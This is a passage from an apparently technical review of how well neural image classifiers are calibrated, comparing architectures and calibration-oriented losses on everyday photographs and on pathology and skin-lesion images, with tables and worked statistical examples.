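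The Wide ResNet in this table has 32 layers and an error of 28.0% on CIFAR-100, while Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported 19.3% for the larger WideResNet-28-10, so its ECE is a poor estimate of that network's ECE. DenseNet's advantage does not hold on ImageNet, where Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 0.063 for a 161-layer DenseNet and 0.055 for a 152-layer ResNet, which was also slightly more accurate.

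Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in the same paper, removed most of the differences between the families and brought the ECE of all four on CIFAR-100 below 0.024. If dividing each network's logits by one number can remove most of the error, the main fault must be that the logits are too large overall, as the mechanism predicts.

### Are accurate networks worse calibrated?

Minderer and colleagues measured the error and ECE of 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet. The classifiers included AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012; large ResNets known as BiT; and two newer designs that do not rely on convolution, the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Several of the newest and most accurate families were also better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks from 2017, so the decline in calibration that Guo and colleagues described had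 not continued.

Within most families, however, larger networks still had lower error but somewhat higher ECE after temperature scaling. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger networks were better on both measures. The trade-off also differed between families. At any given accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, and changing BiT's size could not close the gap. A comparison between families may therefore not show the trade-off that exists within most of them.

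Minderer and colleagues then looked for the cause of the differences between families by pretraining BiT networks on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before fine-tuning them on ImageNet. For the smallest network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, so the amount of data made almost no difference. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate and worse calibrated, much as one would expect from the mechanism. Since neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences, they suspected the architecture, particularly how strongly it builds in assumptions about the layout of an image, but they call this speculation. Families also differ in their training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

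Among BiT networks after temperature scaling, whether ECE rose or fell with the error rate depended on the number of bins. This is because chance affects the observed accuracy of less accurate networks more. With 400 images in a bin, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points if the true accuracy is 60%, but only 1.5 points if it is 90%. Using more bins therefore inflates the ECE of inaccurate networks more than that of accurate ones. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins for their main results, which should have favoured the larger and more accurate networks, so this bias can't be why those networks looked worse calibrated.

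They also asked how much such differences matter in use. In their example, a system may decline to classify an image for a fixed penalty, much as a hospital refers doubtful cases to a specialist. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every referral rate up to 70%. This is unsurprising given the large gap in accuracy and the small gap in calibration, and the result could differ in a clinic where a missed cancer does far more harm than other errors.

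Two studies from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about newer networks. One of them, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), found that the more accurate ImageNet classifiers in its whole collection had lower calibration errors. It also reports that it could not reproduce the opposite finding by Guo and colleagues: its ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 78.3% and an ECE of 0.05, and its DenseNet-161 had 77.1% and 0.06. But Guo and colleagues' own ImageNet figures also show higher accuracy and lower ECE for ResNet-152 than for DenseNet-161. They based their case for a link between accuracy and miscalibration on their CIFAR-100 experiments and the contrast with LeNet, and comparing two ImageNet networks tests neither.

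In the same study, the effect of adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, depended on which networks were tested. It reduced the average ECE from 0.27 to 0.09 in a small group of ResNets but made calibration worse in the broad collection.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that accuracy and calibration conflict in current ImageNet networks. ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer networks were underconfident, meaning their logits were too small, so the mechanism that Guo and colleagues described cannot be the cause. The study suggests that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine. It would send more cases to a specialist, but it could also lead to many needless biopsies at a clinic with a low biopsy threshold, because an underconfident network assigns too little probability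 to a harmless first choice and too much to the other diagnoses, including melanoma.

These comparisons all use networks that different teams trained in different ways. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, by Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), largely avoids that problem by using an existing library of small CNNs built for architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. One part of the library covers 6,466 distinct ways of connecting the layers, and the other covers 32,768 combinations of layer widths. The library includes every design trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 trained networks. Within each part, all networks were trained for the same number of passes through the data.

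Tao and colleagues found that accuracy and ECE were strongly correlated among the 1,000 designs most accurate on CIFAR-10, but not among the top 4,000. A study of only the most accurate networks can therefore find a correlation that does not hold when less accurate ones are included.

The most important result for medical images is that the designs' calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with their rankings on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets contain very similar photographs. The CIFAR-10 rankings had no correlation with those on the shrunken ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate designs the correlation was negative. Results for eleven vision transformers were similar. Tao and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot choose a well-calibrated architecture for one dataset from its results on another. Calibration rankings on everyday photographs are therefore a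 poor guide to rankings on stained tissue or skin lesions.

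## What the networks scored on tissue and skin-lesion images

Calibration rankings on everyday photographs are poor predictors of rankings on tissue or skin images, so a laboratory choosing a network needs results on medical images. In 2022 Popordanoska and colleagues published such results for all four designs on Kather 2016 and DermaMNIST. In their results, the more accurate networks were usually also better calibrated. This may be partly due to how they measured calibration, and later studies of other networks found this pattern less consistently.

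### Four networks on two collections

The researchers trained each network from random weights on 4,000 of the tissue tiles or 7,007 of the skin photographs. They used plain cross-entropy as the loss and a batch size of 64 for both medical collections. They took all other settings, including the preprocessing and training procedure, from the paper that introduced each architecture. They measured canonical calibration with the L1 version of ECE-KDE, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

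| Images | Network | Accuracy | Canonical error | Twice the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather 2016 | ResNet-110 | 0.840 | 0.335 | 0.320 |
| Kather 2016 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.870 | 0.329 | 0.260 |
| Kather 2016 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.933 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| Kather 2016 | DenseNet-40 | 0.913 | 0.244 | 0.174 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110 | 0.720 | 0.579 | 0.560 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.743 | 0.534 | 0.514 |
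| DermaMNIST | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.736 | 0.546 | 0.528 |
| DermaMNIST | DenseNet-40 | 0.741 | 0.573 | 0.518 |

(The last column is simple arithmetic on the accuracies, and its purpose will become clear shortly.)

On the tissue tiles, WideResNet is the most accurate, followed by DenseNet, the ResNet with stochastic depth and the plain ResNet. The networks rank in the same order by canonical error, so WideResNet has both the best accuracy and the best calibration of the four.

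On the skin-lesion images, the ResNet with stochastic depth is best on both accuracy and canonical error, and the plain ResNet is worst on both. Only DenseNet and WideResNet change order between the two measures. DenseNet is half a percentage point more accurate, but WideResNet's canonical error is 0.027 lower. All four networks are within eight percentage points of the accuracy of the class-frequency model, which has zero canonical error.

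Most of the differences on DermaMNIST are too small to interpret. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the three best networks are only 0.7 points apart. The plain ResNet is 2.3 points below the best network, which suggests a real difference but could still be due to chance.

The gaps on Kather 2016 are wider. WideResNet leads the plain ResNet by 9.3 points. With 1,000 independent test tiles, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 points. Tiles from the same slide are not independent, but the lead would still be clear if the standard error were two and a half times as large. WideResNet's two-point lead over DenseNet is much less certain.

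Four networks can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. The same paper has two more exact matches on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet again ranks first on both accuracy and canonical error, followed by DenseNet, stochastic depth and the plain ResNet. The order is the same on CIFAR-100 for accuracy and top-label ECE. These matches add less evidence than independent ones would, because the researchers used the same four designs each time, with much the same settings. Anything in the setup that helped WideResNet on one dataset may have helped it on the others.

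### The largest network was the best calibrated on tissue

WideResNet, the largest of the four networks with 36.5 million parameters, was the best calibrated when trained on 4,000 tiles. DenseNet, with 1.0 million parameters, came second, and the two ResNets, with 1.7 million each, came last, so size alone cannot predict the order. Guo and colleagues had found that calibration got worse as they made ResNets deeper or wider, and on that basis WideResNet should have been the worst calibrated.

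This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, which changed the size of one kind of network and kept the rest of the training fixed. WideResNet's stronger weight decay may also have kept its logits small, and the extra capacity may have mattered little if all four networks could fit nearly every training tile.

The CIFAR-100 results suggest that a wide network's version and training strongly affect its calibration. Guo and colleagues' Wide ResNet had a top-label ECE of 0.150 and ranked behind DenseNet and the ResNet with stochastic depth. Popordanoska and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, which had an error of 23.8%, ranked first with an ECE of 0.073. The other three networks ranked in the same order in both papers.

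The cleanest comparison is still between the two versions of ResNet-110. Stochastic depth, which randomly drops blocks, raised accuracy by 3.0 points on tissue and 2.3 points on skin. It also lowered the canonical calibration error from 0.579 to 0.534 on skin and from 0.335 to 0.329 on tissue, although the tissue improvement is too small to matter much.

### Why this canonical error follows accuracy

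Canonical error and accuracy are separate properties, but in these experiments the estimate of one may depend heavily on the other. For example, a network might always be almost 100% certain. If it is right on a share a of the images it gives a tumour probability of about 100%, then that probability is too high by 1 − a, and its other probabilities are too low by a total of 1 − a. The L1 canonical error is the sum, 2(1 − a), which is twice the error rate, so this network's canonical error falls as its accuracy rises.

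A kernel estimate with too narrow a bandwidth produces nearly the same figure for another reason. In effect, it compares each forecast with one neighbour's label. If the forecast gives the true diagnosis a probability p_true, the distance between the two is

(1 − p_true) + (1 − p_true) = 2(1 − p_true)

The first bracket is the gap between 1 and the probability the network gave the true diagnosis, and the second is the total probability it gave the other diagnoses. Averaged over the test set, their sum is 2 × (1 − the average probability of the true diagnosis). When a network is usually very confident, that average probability is close to its accuracy, so the estimate is again near twice the error rate.

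The measured values fit this pattern well. On DermaMNIST, three of the four canonical errors are within 0.02 of twice the error rate. On Kather 2016, the plain ResNet's canonical error is equally close, and the other three are 0.04 to 0.07 above twice the error rate. On CIFAR-10, all four are slightly below twice the error rate, by no more than 0.02.

All eight medical values of the canonical error are more than twice the network's error rate, which is the limit for a network that is overconfident in its first choice for every forecast. When a network is overconfident in its first choice, the diagnoses that occur more often than predicted must be among the others. Their total excess cannot be larger than the share of images on which the first choice is wrong, and the canonical error is twice that excess. Either the networks were underconfident on some images, or the estimates are too high,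 as Zhou and colleagues' findings on the bandwidth rule give reason to expect.

So the table is good evidence that higher accuracy did not come with worse canonical calibration in these networks, but only weak evidence that the more accurate designs have confidence scores that better indicate when their predictions are wrong. Dividing each network's canonical error by twice its error rate nearly reverses the ranking on tissue, with the plain ResNet lowest (1.05) and DenseNet highest (1.40). That ratio is not a proper measure of calibration either, but it shows how much the ranking depends on accuracy.

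The paper reports top-label ECE, which would help to settle this, only for the CIFAR photographs. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 43% of the error rate for the plain ResNet, 41% with stochastic depth, 38% for DenseNet and 31% for WideResNet. The more accurate networks were therefore also less overconfident relative to the errors they still made. It is unknown whether the same holds for the tissue and skin images.

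### What else differed between the networks

Taking each network's training settings from its own paper is a reasonable way to treat the designs fairly, but it means the comparison is between settings as much as architectures. Those settings were chosen for datasets like CIFAR, with 45,000 or more training images. A weight decay or learning rate that works well on 45,000 photographs may work badly on 4,000 tissue tiles, and it may work better for some designs than for others.

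The table gives one value for each network and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The bootstrap intervals in the researchers' plots don't measure that variation either. On the corrected DermaMNIST, ResNet-50's results had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs, more than twice the gap between the three best networks here.

Canonical error may vary even more. In the table, DenseNet's error on DermaMNIST is 0.573, but the paper's discussion of its plots gives 66% for the same network on the same images, before any change to the loss. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the two figures come from separate runs, chance in training changed the error by about 0.09, twice the gap between the best and worst of the four networks.

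DermaMNIST's tiny photographs are a further reason not to assume that its ranking holds for full-sized ones.

### One recipe, three sizes and three ways to train

Sambyal and colleagues removed the largest of these confounds by training three ResNet networks with the same optimiser, weight decay and batch size. They used ResNet-18 (11 million parameters), ResNet-50 (23 million) and a 50-layer WideResNet (66 million). Their data were a version of PatchCamelyon, retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, and a small set of chest X-rays. For the first two datasets, they trained on 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images and tested on 2,000 others, repeating each experiment three times.

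The researchers compared three ways of training the networks. The first started from random weights. The second used pretraining, in which a network first learns to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then continues training on the medical images. The third also used a pretrained network, but trained it to predict both the diagnosis and whether the image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Training on rotations is called self-supervised because the computer generates the labels when it rotates the images, so nobody has to label them by hand.

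Pretraining improved performance considerably, while larger networks improved it only slightly. On the retinal photographs, adding the rotation task to pretraining improved every calibration measure for every network and training-set size, with similar or better accuracy. The WideResNet benefited most. Adding the task also improved calibration on PatchCamelyon, but by less.

The rotation task probably works by making the training images harder to fit, as stochastic depth does. A network that must also retain information about orientation cannot use all its capacity to raise the logit of the correct diagnosis. Part of the benefit may simply come from training the network to diagnose rotated copies of each image.

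On the retinal photographs, networks trained from random weights were often slightly better calibrated than those pretrained without the rotation task, and sometimes better calibrated than those with it, but they were much less accurate. There is no such conflict between accuracy and calibration in the 2022 comparison, because all its networks started from random weights. The conflict may arise because a network that has learned little makes predictions close to the class frequencies, which are well calibrated.

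Even this conflict depends on the measure of calibration. Pretraining improved the Brier score on the retinal photographs for every network, but its effect on ECE was mixed. The two measures differ because the Brier score combines calibration and refinement. Pretraining helped the networks separate the grades of disease, which lowers the refinement term, so the total can fall even if calibration stays the same or gets slightly worse.

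The researchers also examined whether the spread of the networks' weights could explain the differences in calibration. On the retinal photographs, the networks trained from random weights had the widest spread and the lowest calibration errors, while the pretrained networks without the rotation task had the narrowest spread and high errors. This seems to conflict with other experiments, in which networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated. On PatchCamelyon, the two kinds of pretrained network had almost the same spread, but those with the rotation task were better calibrated. The spread of the weights can therefore explain only part of the differences, and the researchers report the relationship as a correlation.

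On the chest X-rays, larger networks trained from random weights were less accurate and less well calibrated. The whole dataset has only 317 images, with about 63 in the test set, so this result is not clear evidence that excess capacity is harmful.

### Breast tissue: rankings that change with the collection

Even among tissue images, networks may rank differently from one collection to another. Nayak and Panicker (2026), in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer*, measured the ECE of five networks on two sets of breast tissue images. BreakHis has 7,909 microscope images from 82 patients at four magnifications. The other set consists of patches, 50 pixels across, from slides of invasive ductal carcinoma, and the researchers used 10,000 of them. Both tasks have two classes, so the ECE here compares the predicted probability of cancer with how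 often cancer occurred.

Four of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, two DenseNets with 121 and 201 layers, and VGG16, an older design without skip connections. The researchers left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained only a new final layer. They trained the fifth network, a small CNN with three convolutional blocks, from scratch.

| Network | ECE on BreakHis | ECE on carcinoma patches |
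|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Small CNN | 0.018 | 0.063 |
| VGG16 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | 0.018 |

DenseNet-121 was the worst calibrated of the five networks on BreakHis and the best on the patches. ResNet-50 ranked first in calibration on BreakHis and fourth on the patches. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5, but with only five networks, this is consistent with no relation.

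Much of the BreakHis column could be noise. The researchers held out 30% of the images, about 2,370, and sorted the predictions into ten bins. On a test set of that size, a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if its predictions were spread evenly over the bins, and about 0.013 if four-fifths of them were in the two end bins. Three of the five networks have ECEs in that range. On the patches, the ECEs of ResNet-50 and the small CNN are too high to be explained by this noise.

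The paper's accuracies come from different training runs than these calibration errors, with the pretrained networks fine-tuned instead of frozen. DenseNet-121 had the highest accuracy on both sets, 96.5% on BreakHis and 97.9% on the patches, but the network that scored 96.5% is not the one with an ECE of 0.031. The results therefore don't establish that accuracy and calibration conflict on BreakHis or agree on the patches, though they appear to. Nayak and Panicker warn that the calibration runs had a shorter training schedule and lower accuracy, and that readers should use them only to compare calibration.

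The small CNN's poor result on the patches is only weak evidence that pretraining helps calibration, because its training also differed in several other ways, including how the images were prepared. On BreakHis, it was better calibrated than two of the pretrained networks. The researchers also used a single random seed throughout.

### Vision transformers on skin lesions

Since about 2021, many image classifiers have been vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. On ImageNet, they have often been better calibrated than CNNs of similar accuracy, but the evidence so far suggests that they are worse calibrated on medical images.

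*Beyond Overconfidence*, which found that the newest ImageNet networks were underconfident, also tested networks on four collections of medical images: HAM10000, breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays and retinal scans. It fine-tuned two CNNs, ResNet and the more recent ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT and BEiT. (BEiT is pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images.) On all four collections, the CNNs were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers, whether the design was old or new.

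On the skin lesions and the other medical images, ConvNeXt beat ViT on both measures, so the trade-off that the same study found between the two on ImageNet did not appear.

The researchers suggest that the small filters of a CNN suit medical images, where the important differences are often in local texture. A transformer has to learn from data that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, and a medical collection has few examples to learn this from. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. The amount of pretraining is less likely to explain the CNNs' better results. If the networks started from the same weights as in the ImageNet tests, ResNet had learned from the smaller version of ImageNet, while ConvNeXt and both transformers had learned from a much larger one. ResNet and ConvNeXt both did better than the transformers.

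The training and test splits appear to be MedMNIST's, given the names and sizes of the collections. If so, DermaMNIST's leak between training and test images affects the skin-lesion results, and the comparison between CNNs and transformers could partly reflect how well they memorise lesions. The ultrasound collection also has only 780 images.

A transformer can still give usable probabilities for skin lesions. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) combines a transformer with patient information and reports low class-wise errors for several diagnoses after temperature scaling.

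### Frozen foundation models for pathology

Pathology laboratories now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses attached. The laboratory passes each tile through the frozen model, which turns it into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers called an embedding. It then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier in which each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. The laboratory trains only the probe, so an ordinary computer is enough.

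Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight such models, with 86 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on six collections of tissue tiles, including PatchCamelyon and NCT-CRC-HE. He trained the probes on six shares of the available labels, from 1% to 100%, with three random seeds each, for 864 probes in total. He measured performance by AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive tile higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

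The probes were mostly underconfident, unlike the CNNs of the 2010s, which were overconfident. After averaging over the seeds, the probes' logits were too small in 252 of the 288 combinations of model, collection and share of labels. The cause was the penalty on the probe's weights, which Koyun kept at the same strength whether the probe had seven training tiles or 262,144.

A variant of the earlier toy example of weight decay shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are two classes, every embedding has length one, and the embeddings of the two classes point in exactly opposite directions. The probe then needs only one weight w, and with n training tiles it minimises

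w²/2 + n × log(1 + e^(−w))

Unlike the cross-entropy, the penalty does not grow with the number of tiles, n. The loss is therefore smallest when w = n(1 − p), where p is the confidence. The classes are perfectly separable and the probe is right every time, so more labels raise its confidence without changing its accuracy. The confidence is only 80% with seven tiles, but 99.0% with 483 and 99.996% with 262,144.

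Koyun's results follow this pattern. Underconfidence was the rule on the collections with many classes and few labels, while overconfidence appeared mainly on PatchCamelyon once the probe had a quarter or more of its 262,144 training tiles. (It also appeared on one small collection where the probes put almost every tile into the same class.)

Pretraining itself gives the classifier better features, which improves refinement. Its effect on confidence, and so on calibration, depends largely on how much of the network the laboratory then trains. If the laboratory fine-tunes every layer, the network can still fit a small training set almost perfectly and become overconfident, much like one trained from scratch. If it trains only a penalised probe on a few hundred tiles, the logits may stay too small, leaving the classifier underconfident.

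With all the labels, models with higher AUROC tended to have lower ECE. The rank correlation between higher AUROC and lower ECE was 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.86. With only 1% of the labels, it was −0.46, with an interval from −0.85 to −0.05, so models that separated the classes better tended to be worse calibrated. That 1% ranged from seven tiles on a lung collection to 2,620 on PatchCamelyon.

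Some of the well-calibrated probes at 1% had learned very little. CLIP, a general model that Koyun included as a baseline because it had no special training in pathology, had the worst AUROC on a seven-class collection of breast tumours but ranked first for calibration after temperature scaling. A laboratory that chose by ECE alone would have picked it, even though its probe put 92% of the test tiles into a single class and so resembled the class-frequency model.

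The apparent trade-off between accuracy and calibration when labels are scarce depends on the strength of the penalty. Koyun repeated the experiment with five penalty strengths on three of the collections. The models' ranking by AUROC hardly changed. Its agreement with the original ranking averaged 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For ECE, the agreement was 0.02. The reversal at 1% of the labels weakened when he relaxed the penalty and changed direction when he made it much stronger. Koyun concludes that his calibration rankings describe the whole procedure rather than the foundation models themselves.

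Changing one training setting substantially changed the calibration ranking of eight frozen models but left their AUROC ranking almost intact. This matters for the 2022 comparison too, because Popordanoska and colleagues' four networks differed in weight decay, a penalty of the same kind as that setting, as well as in architecture. A full CNN may not respond as strongly as a linear probe, but the published table doesn't show how much of WideResNet's lead in calibration would remain if all four networks had the same weight decay.

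Koyun also compared PatchCamelyon with Camelyon17, another collection for detecting tumour in lymph nodes. The eight models' AUROC rankings agreed fairly well between the two, but their calibration rankings after temperature scaling did not. The cause is uncertain because the tiles differ in source and size, and he prepared the images for some models differently. As with the two sets of breast tissue, good calibration on one collection was a poor predictor of good calibration on the other.

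An overall ECE can also hide which images a model is poorly calibrated on. *SCALE* (2026) tested linear probes on frozen pathology models, using images labelled by seven pathologists. It grouped the images by how closely the pathologists agreed and calculated the ECE for each group. For every model, most of the calibration error came from images on which the pathologists split four to three.

Doctors would most want a reliable probability in these disputed cases, but the finding needs careful interpretation. Suppose a network assigns 80% confidence to every image in a group, of which three-quarters are easy and one-quarter are disputed. If it is right on 90% of the easy images and 50% of the disputed ones, it is right on 80% overall and is perfectly calibrated on the group. Yet it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the disputed images and underconfident by 10 on the easy ones. An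 error concentrated in disputed cases may therefore mean that the network cannot distinguish them from easy ones. This would be a failure of refinement, which no adjustment based only on the network's probabilities could fix.

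## Training for better calibration and its cost in accuracy

The results so far come from networks trained with plain cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the logits grow. To get more trustworthy probabilities, a laboratory can change the loss for each image or add a penalty for miscalibration. Popordanoska and colleagues tried three such changes on all four networks. In most of their medical comparisons, the network with the lower calibration error was also more accurate. Other studies found that training for calibration reduced accuracy.

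### Changing the loss for each image

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability of the true diagnosis, rises:

Focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.343 when p is 30% and 0.001 when p is 90%. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore barely reduces the loss, and most of the training signal comes from images where p is still low. Popordanoska and colleagues used a version called FL-53, which sets γ to 5 when p is below 20% and to 3 otherwise.

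Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities does not minimise the average loss. Suppose that 80% of a group of similar lesions are moles and the rest are melanomas. With two classes and γ = 3, the expected loss is lowest when the network predicts a 59% probability of a mole. If 99% are moles, that prediction is 78%. These less extreme probabilities can offset the overconfidence of an overfitted network, but the two effects need not cancel exactly.

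Label smoothing changes the targets instead. Cross-entropy normally has a target of 1 for the true diagnosis and 0 for the others. With K diagnoses and a smoothing strength α, the target for diagnosis k becomes

y_k × (1 − α) + α/K

where y_k is the original target. With seven diagnoses and α = 0.1, the targets are 91.4% for the true diagnosis and 1.4% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the true diagnosis has a logit 4.2 above the rest, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit.

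Smoothing can cause problems at low probabilities, where the threshold for biopsy usually lies. If the network only distinguishes melanomas from harmless lesions, the same α sets the target for the absent class at 5%. A network that reproduced its targets would never give a melanoma probability below 5%, so every patient would have a biopsy at the 4.8% threshold from the earlier example.

A related method, mixup, blends two training images and uses each image's share of the blend as the target for its class. A blend of 70% mole image and 30% melanoma image has targets of 70% for mole and 30% for melanoma.

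### Adding a penalty for miscalibration

Other methods keep the cross-entropy and add a second term, which the computer calculates for each batch of training images. The simplest comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*. It penalises the gap between the batch's accuracy and its average confidence:

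Loss = cross-entropy + β × |accuracy − average confidence|

For most tasks they set the weight β between 10 and 15. The penalty compares only the average confidence and average accuracy of a batch, so opposite errors can cancel. If half of a batch has a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other half has a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60%, both averages are 75% and the penalty is zero.

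The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) reduces this problem by comparing images that have similar confidence. Let c_i be 1 if the network classifies image i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let p_i be its confidence. For a batch of m images,

MMCE² = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − p_i)(c_j − p_j) × k(p_i, p_j)

The kernel k is a similarity weight that is largest when the two confidences are equal. Suppose k is 1 in that case, and a network gives ten images a confidence of 90% but classifies only seven correctly. The differences c_i − p_i add up to 7 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.9 = −2, so MMCE² is 4/100 and MMCE is 0.2, the gap between the 90% confidence and the 70% accuracy. If k were 1 for every pair of images, MMCE would equal Liang and colleagues' penalty.

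Correct answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so a reweighted version of MMCE gives the two groups equal total weight. When all images in a batch have the same confidence p, the reweighted MMCE² is proportional to (2p − 1)², which is smallest at 50% confidence regardless of accuracy. Reweighting can therefore push a perfectly calibrated network towards underconfidence.

Both of these penalties concern only the first-ranked diagnosis. The kernel estimate of canonical error, ECE-KDE, covers the whole list of probabilities, and Popordanoska and colleagues used it as a penalty with a weight λ:

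Loss = cross-entropy + λ × ECE-KDE

They found that values of λ from 0.001 to 0.2 gave a good balance between accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-10, the extra calculation added only 1% to 4% to the training time.

A variant with squared errors shows how a penalty like this can cost accuracy. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the refinement, so adding λ times the squared calibration error gives

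Loss = (1 + λ) × squared calibration error + refinement

The perfect forecast still has the lowest loss. But if a network cannot reduce one term without increasing the other, a larger λ favours calibration at the expense of separating the diagnoses. With a very large λ, the refinement term hardly affects the choice of model, and the class-frequency model, which ignores the photograph, would be close to the best solution. The experiments used cross-entropy and the L1 error, which do not separate as neatly into calibration and refinement, but the same trade-off exists.

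These penalties also share a weakness because they are calculated on training images. If a network gets a whole batch right, the calibrated confidence for that batch is 100%. Liang and colleagues' penalty is then 1 minus the average confidence, so it pushes confidence up. It can hold confidence down only while the network still makes mistakes on the training images. In one of their examples without the penalty, the loss on test images began to rise after the seventh pass through the data, while the training loss kept falling. With the penalty, both losses stayed level.

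### Three alternatives on the four networks

The first number in each cell below is the accuracy and the second is the canonical calibration error, estimated by ECE-KDE. All results are from before temperature scaling.

| Images | Network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MMCE penalty | ECE-KDE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather 2016 | ResNet-110 | 0.840 / 0.335 | 0.844 / 0.325 | 0.860 / 0.343 | 0.860 / 0.311 |
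| Kather 2016 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.870 / 0.329 | 0.885 / 0.209 | 0.900 / 0.235 | 0.914 / 0.198 |
| Kather 2016 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.933 / 0.177 | 0.873 / 0.270 | 0.899 / 0.201 | 0.921 / 0.162 |
| Kather 2016 | DenseNet-40 | 0.913 / 0.244 | 0.916 / 0.165 | 0.930 / 0.159 | 0.941 / 0.114 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110 | 0.720 / 0.579 | 0.674 / 0.684 | 0.721 / 0.575 | 0.744 / 0.467 |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 0.743 / 0.534 | 0.689 / 0.567 | 0.753 / 0.470 | 0.764 / 0.461 |
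| DermaMNIST | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.736 / 0.546 | 0.715 / 0.623 | 0.741 / 0.470 | 0.754 / 0.455 |
| DermaMNIST | DenseNet-40 | 0.741 / 0.573 | 0.705 / 0.577 | 0.758 / 0.514 | 0.748 / 0.366 |

On the skin lesions, focal loss lowered the accuracy of all four networks by 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points and did not improve the calibration of any. ResNet-110's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 67.4%, barely above the 66.9% that a model scores by always predicting "mole". On the tissue tiles, focal loss improved both accuracy and calibration for three networks, including DenseNet, and made both worse for WideResNet.

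The pull towards the middle may explain some of the poor calibration on DermaMNIST, but it does not explain the lost accuracy, because the right diagnosis in the two-class example still ranks first when its forecast is 59% instead of 80%. Accuracy may have fallen because the other training settings, which came from each architecture's own paper, suit cross-entropy better than focal loss.

The ECE-KDE penalty lowered the canonical calibration error in all eight medical comparisons and raised accuracy in seven. DenseNet improved most. On tissue, its error fell from 0.244 to 0.114 and its accuracy rose by 2.8 points. On skin, its error fell from 0.573 to 0.366 and its accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

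Some of this gain in calibration comes from the gain in accuracy, because a network that is always nearly certain has a canonical error of twice its error rate. For DenseNet on tissue, twice the error rate fell by 0.056, a little under half of the 0.130 drop in canonical error. On skin, twice the error rate fell by only 0.014 while canonical error fell by 0.207, so the gain in accuracy can explain little of the improvement there.

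The choice of loss also changed which architecture did best. On tissue, DenseNet led on both measures with each of the three alternatives to plain cross-entropy. WideResNet's lead with plain cross-entropy may therefore not hold for a laboratory that trains with a different loss.

Liang and colleagues tested their penalty on the same tissue collection with larger networks. They froze the layers of four networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained a small classifier on top of each. With the penalty, DenseNet-121 improved from 93.9% to 94.1% in accuracy and from 0.030 to 0.024 in top-label ECE. ResNet-50 got worse on both, from 93.6% to 92.3% and from 0.025 to 0.030. These figures are averages of two training runs, tested on about 1,000 tiles. With that few tiles, even a perfectly calibrated network could have a measured ECE of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance, so neither change in ECE is good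 evidence that the penalty affected calibration.

Across four medical datasets, the penalty reduced the networks' average ECE from 0.101 to 0.035, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 83.1% to 83.5%. About 95% of the improvement in ECE came from mammograms and chest X-rays, where the networks had been far more overconfident than on tissue. Although average accuracy rose, AlexNet's accuracy on mammograms fell from 67.7% to 62.9% as its ECE fell from 0.216 to 0.059.

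### How to draw and read an accuracy-calibration plot

Such trade-offs are easier to see in a plot than in a table. Each trained network is a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and calibration error on the vertical axis, so more accurate networks lie further right and better calibrated ones lie lower. One network Pareto-dominates another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. If one network's point is further right but higher than another's, the two represent a trade-off.

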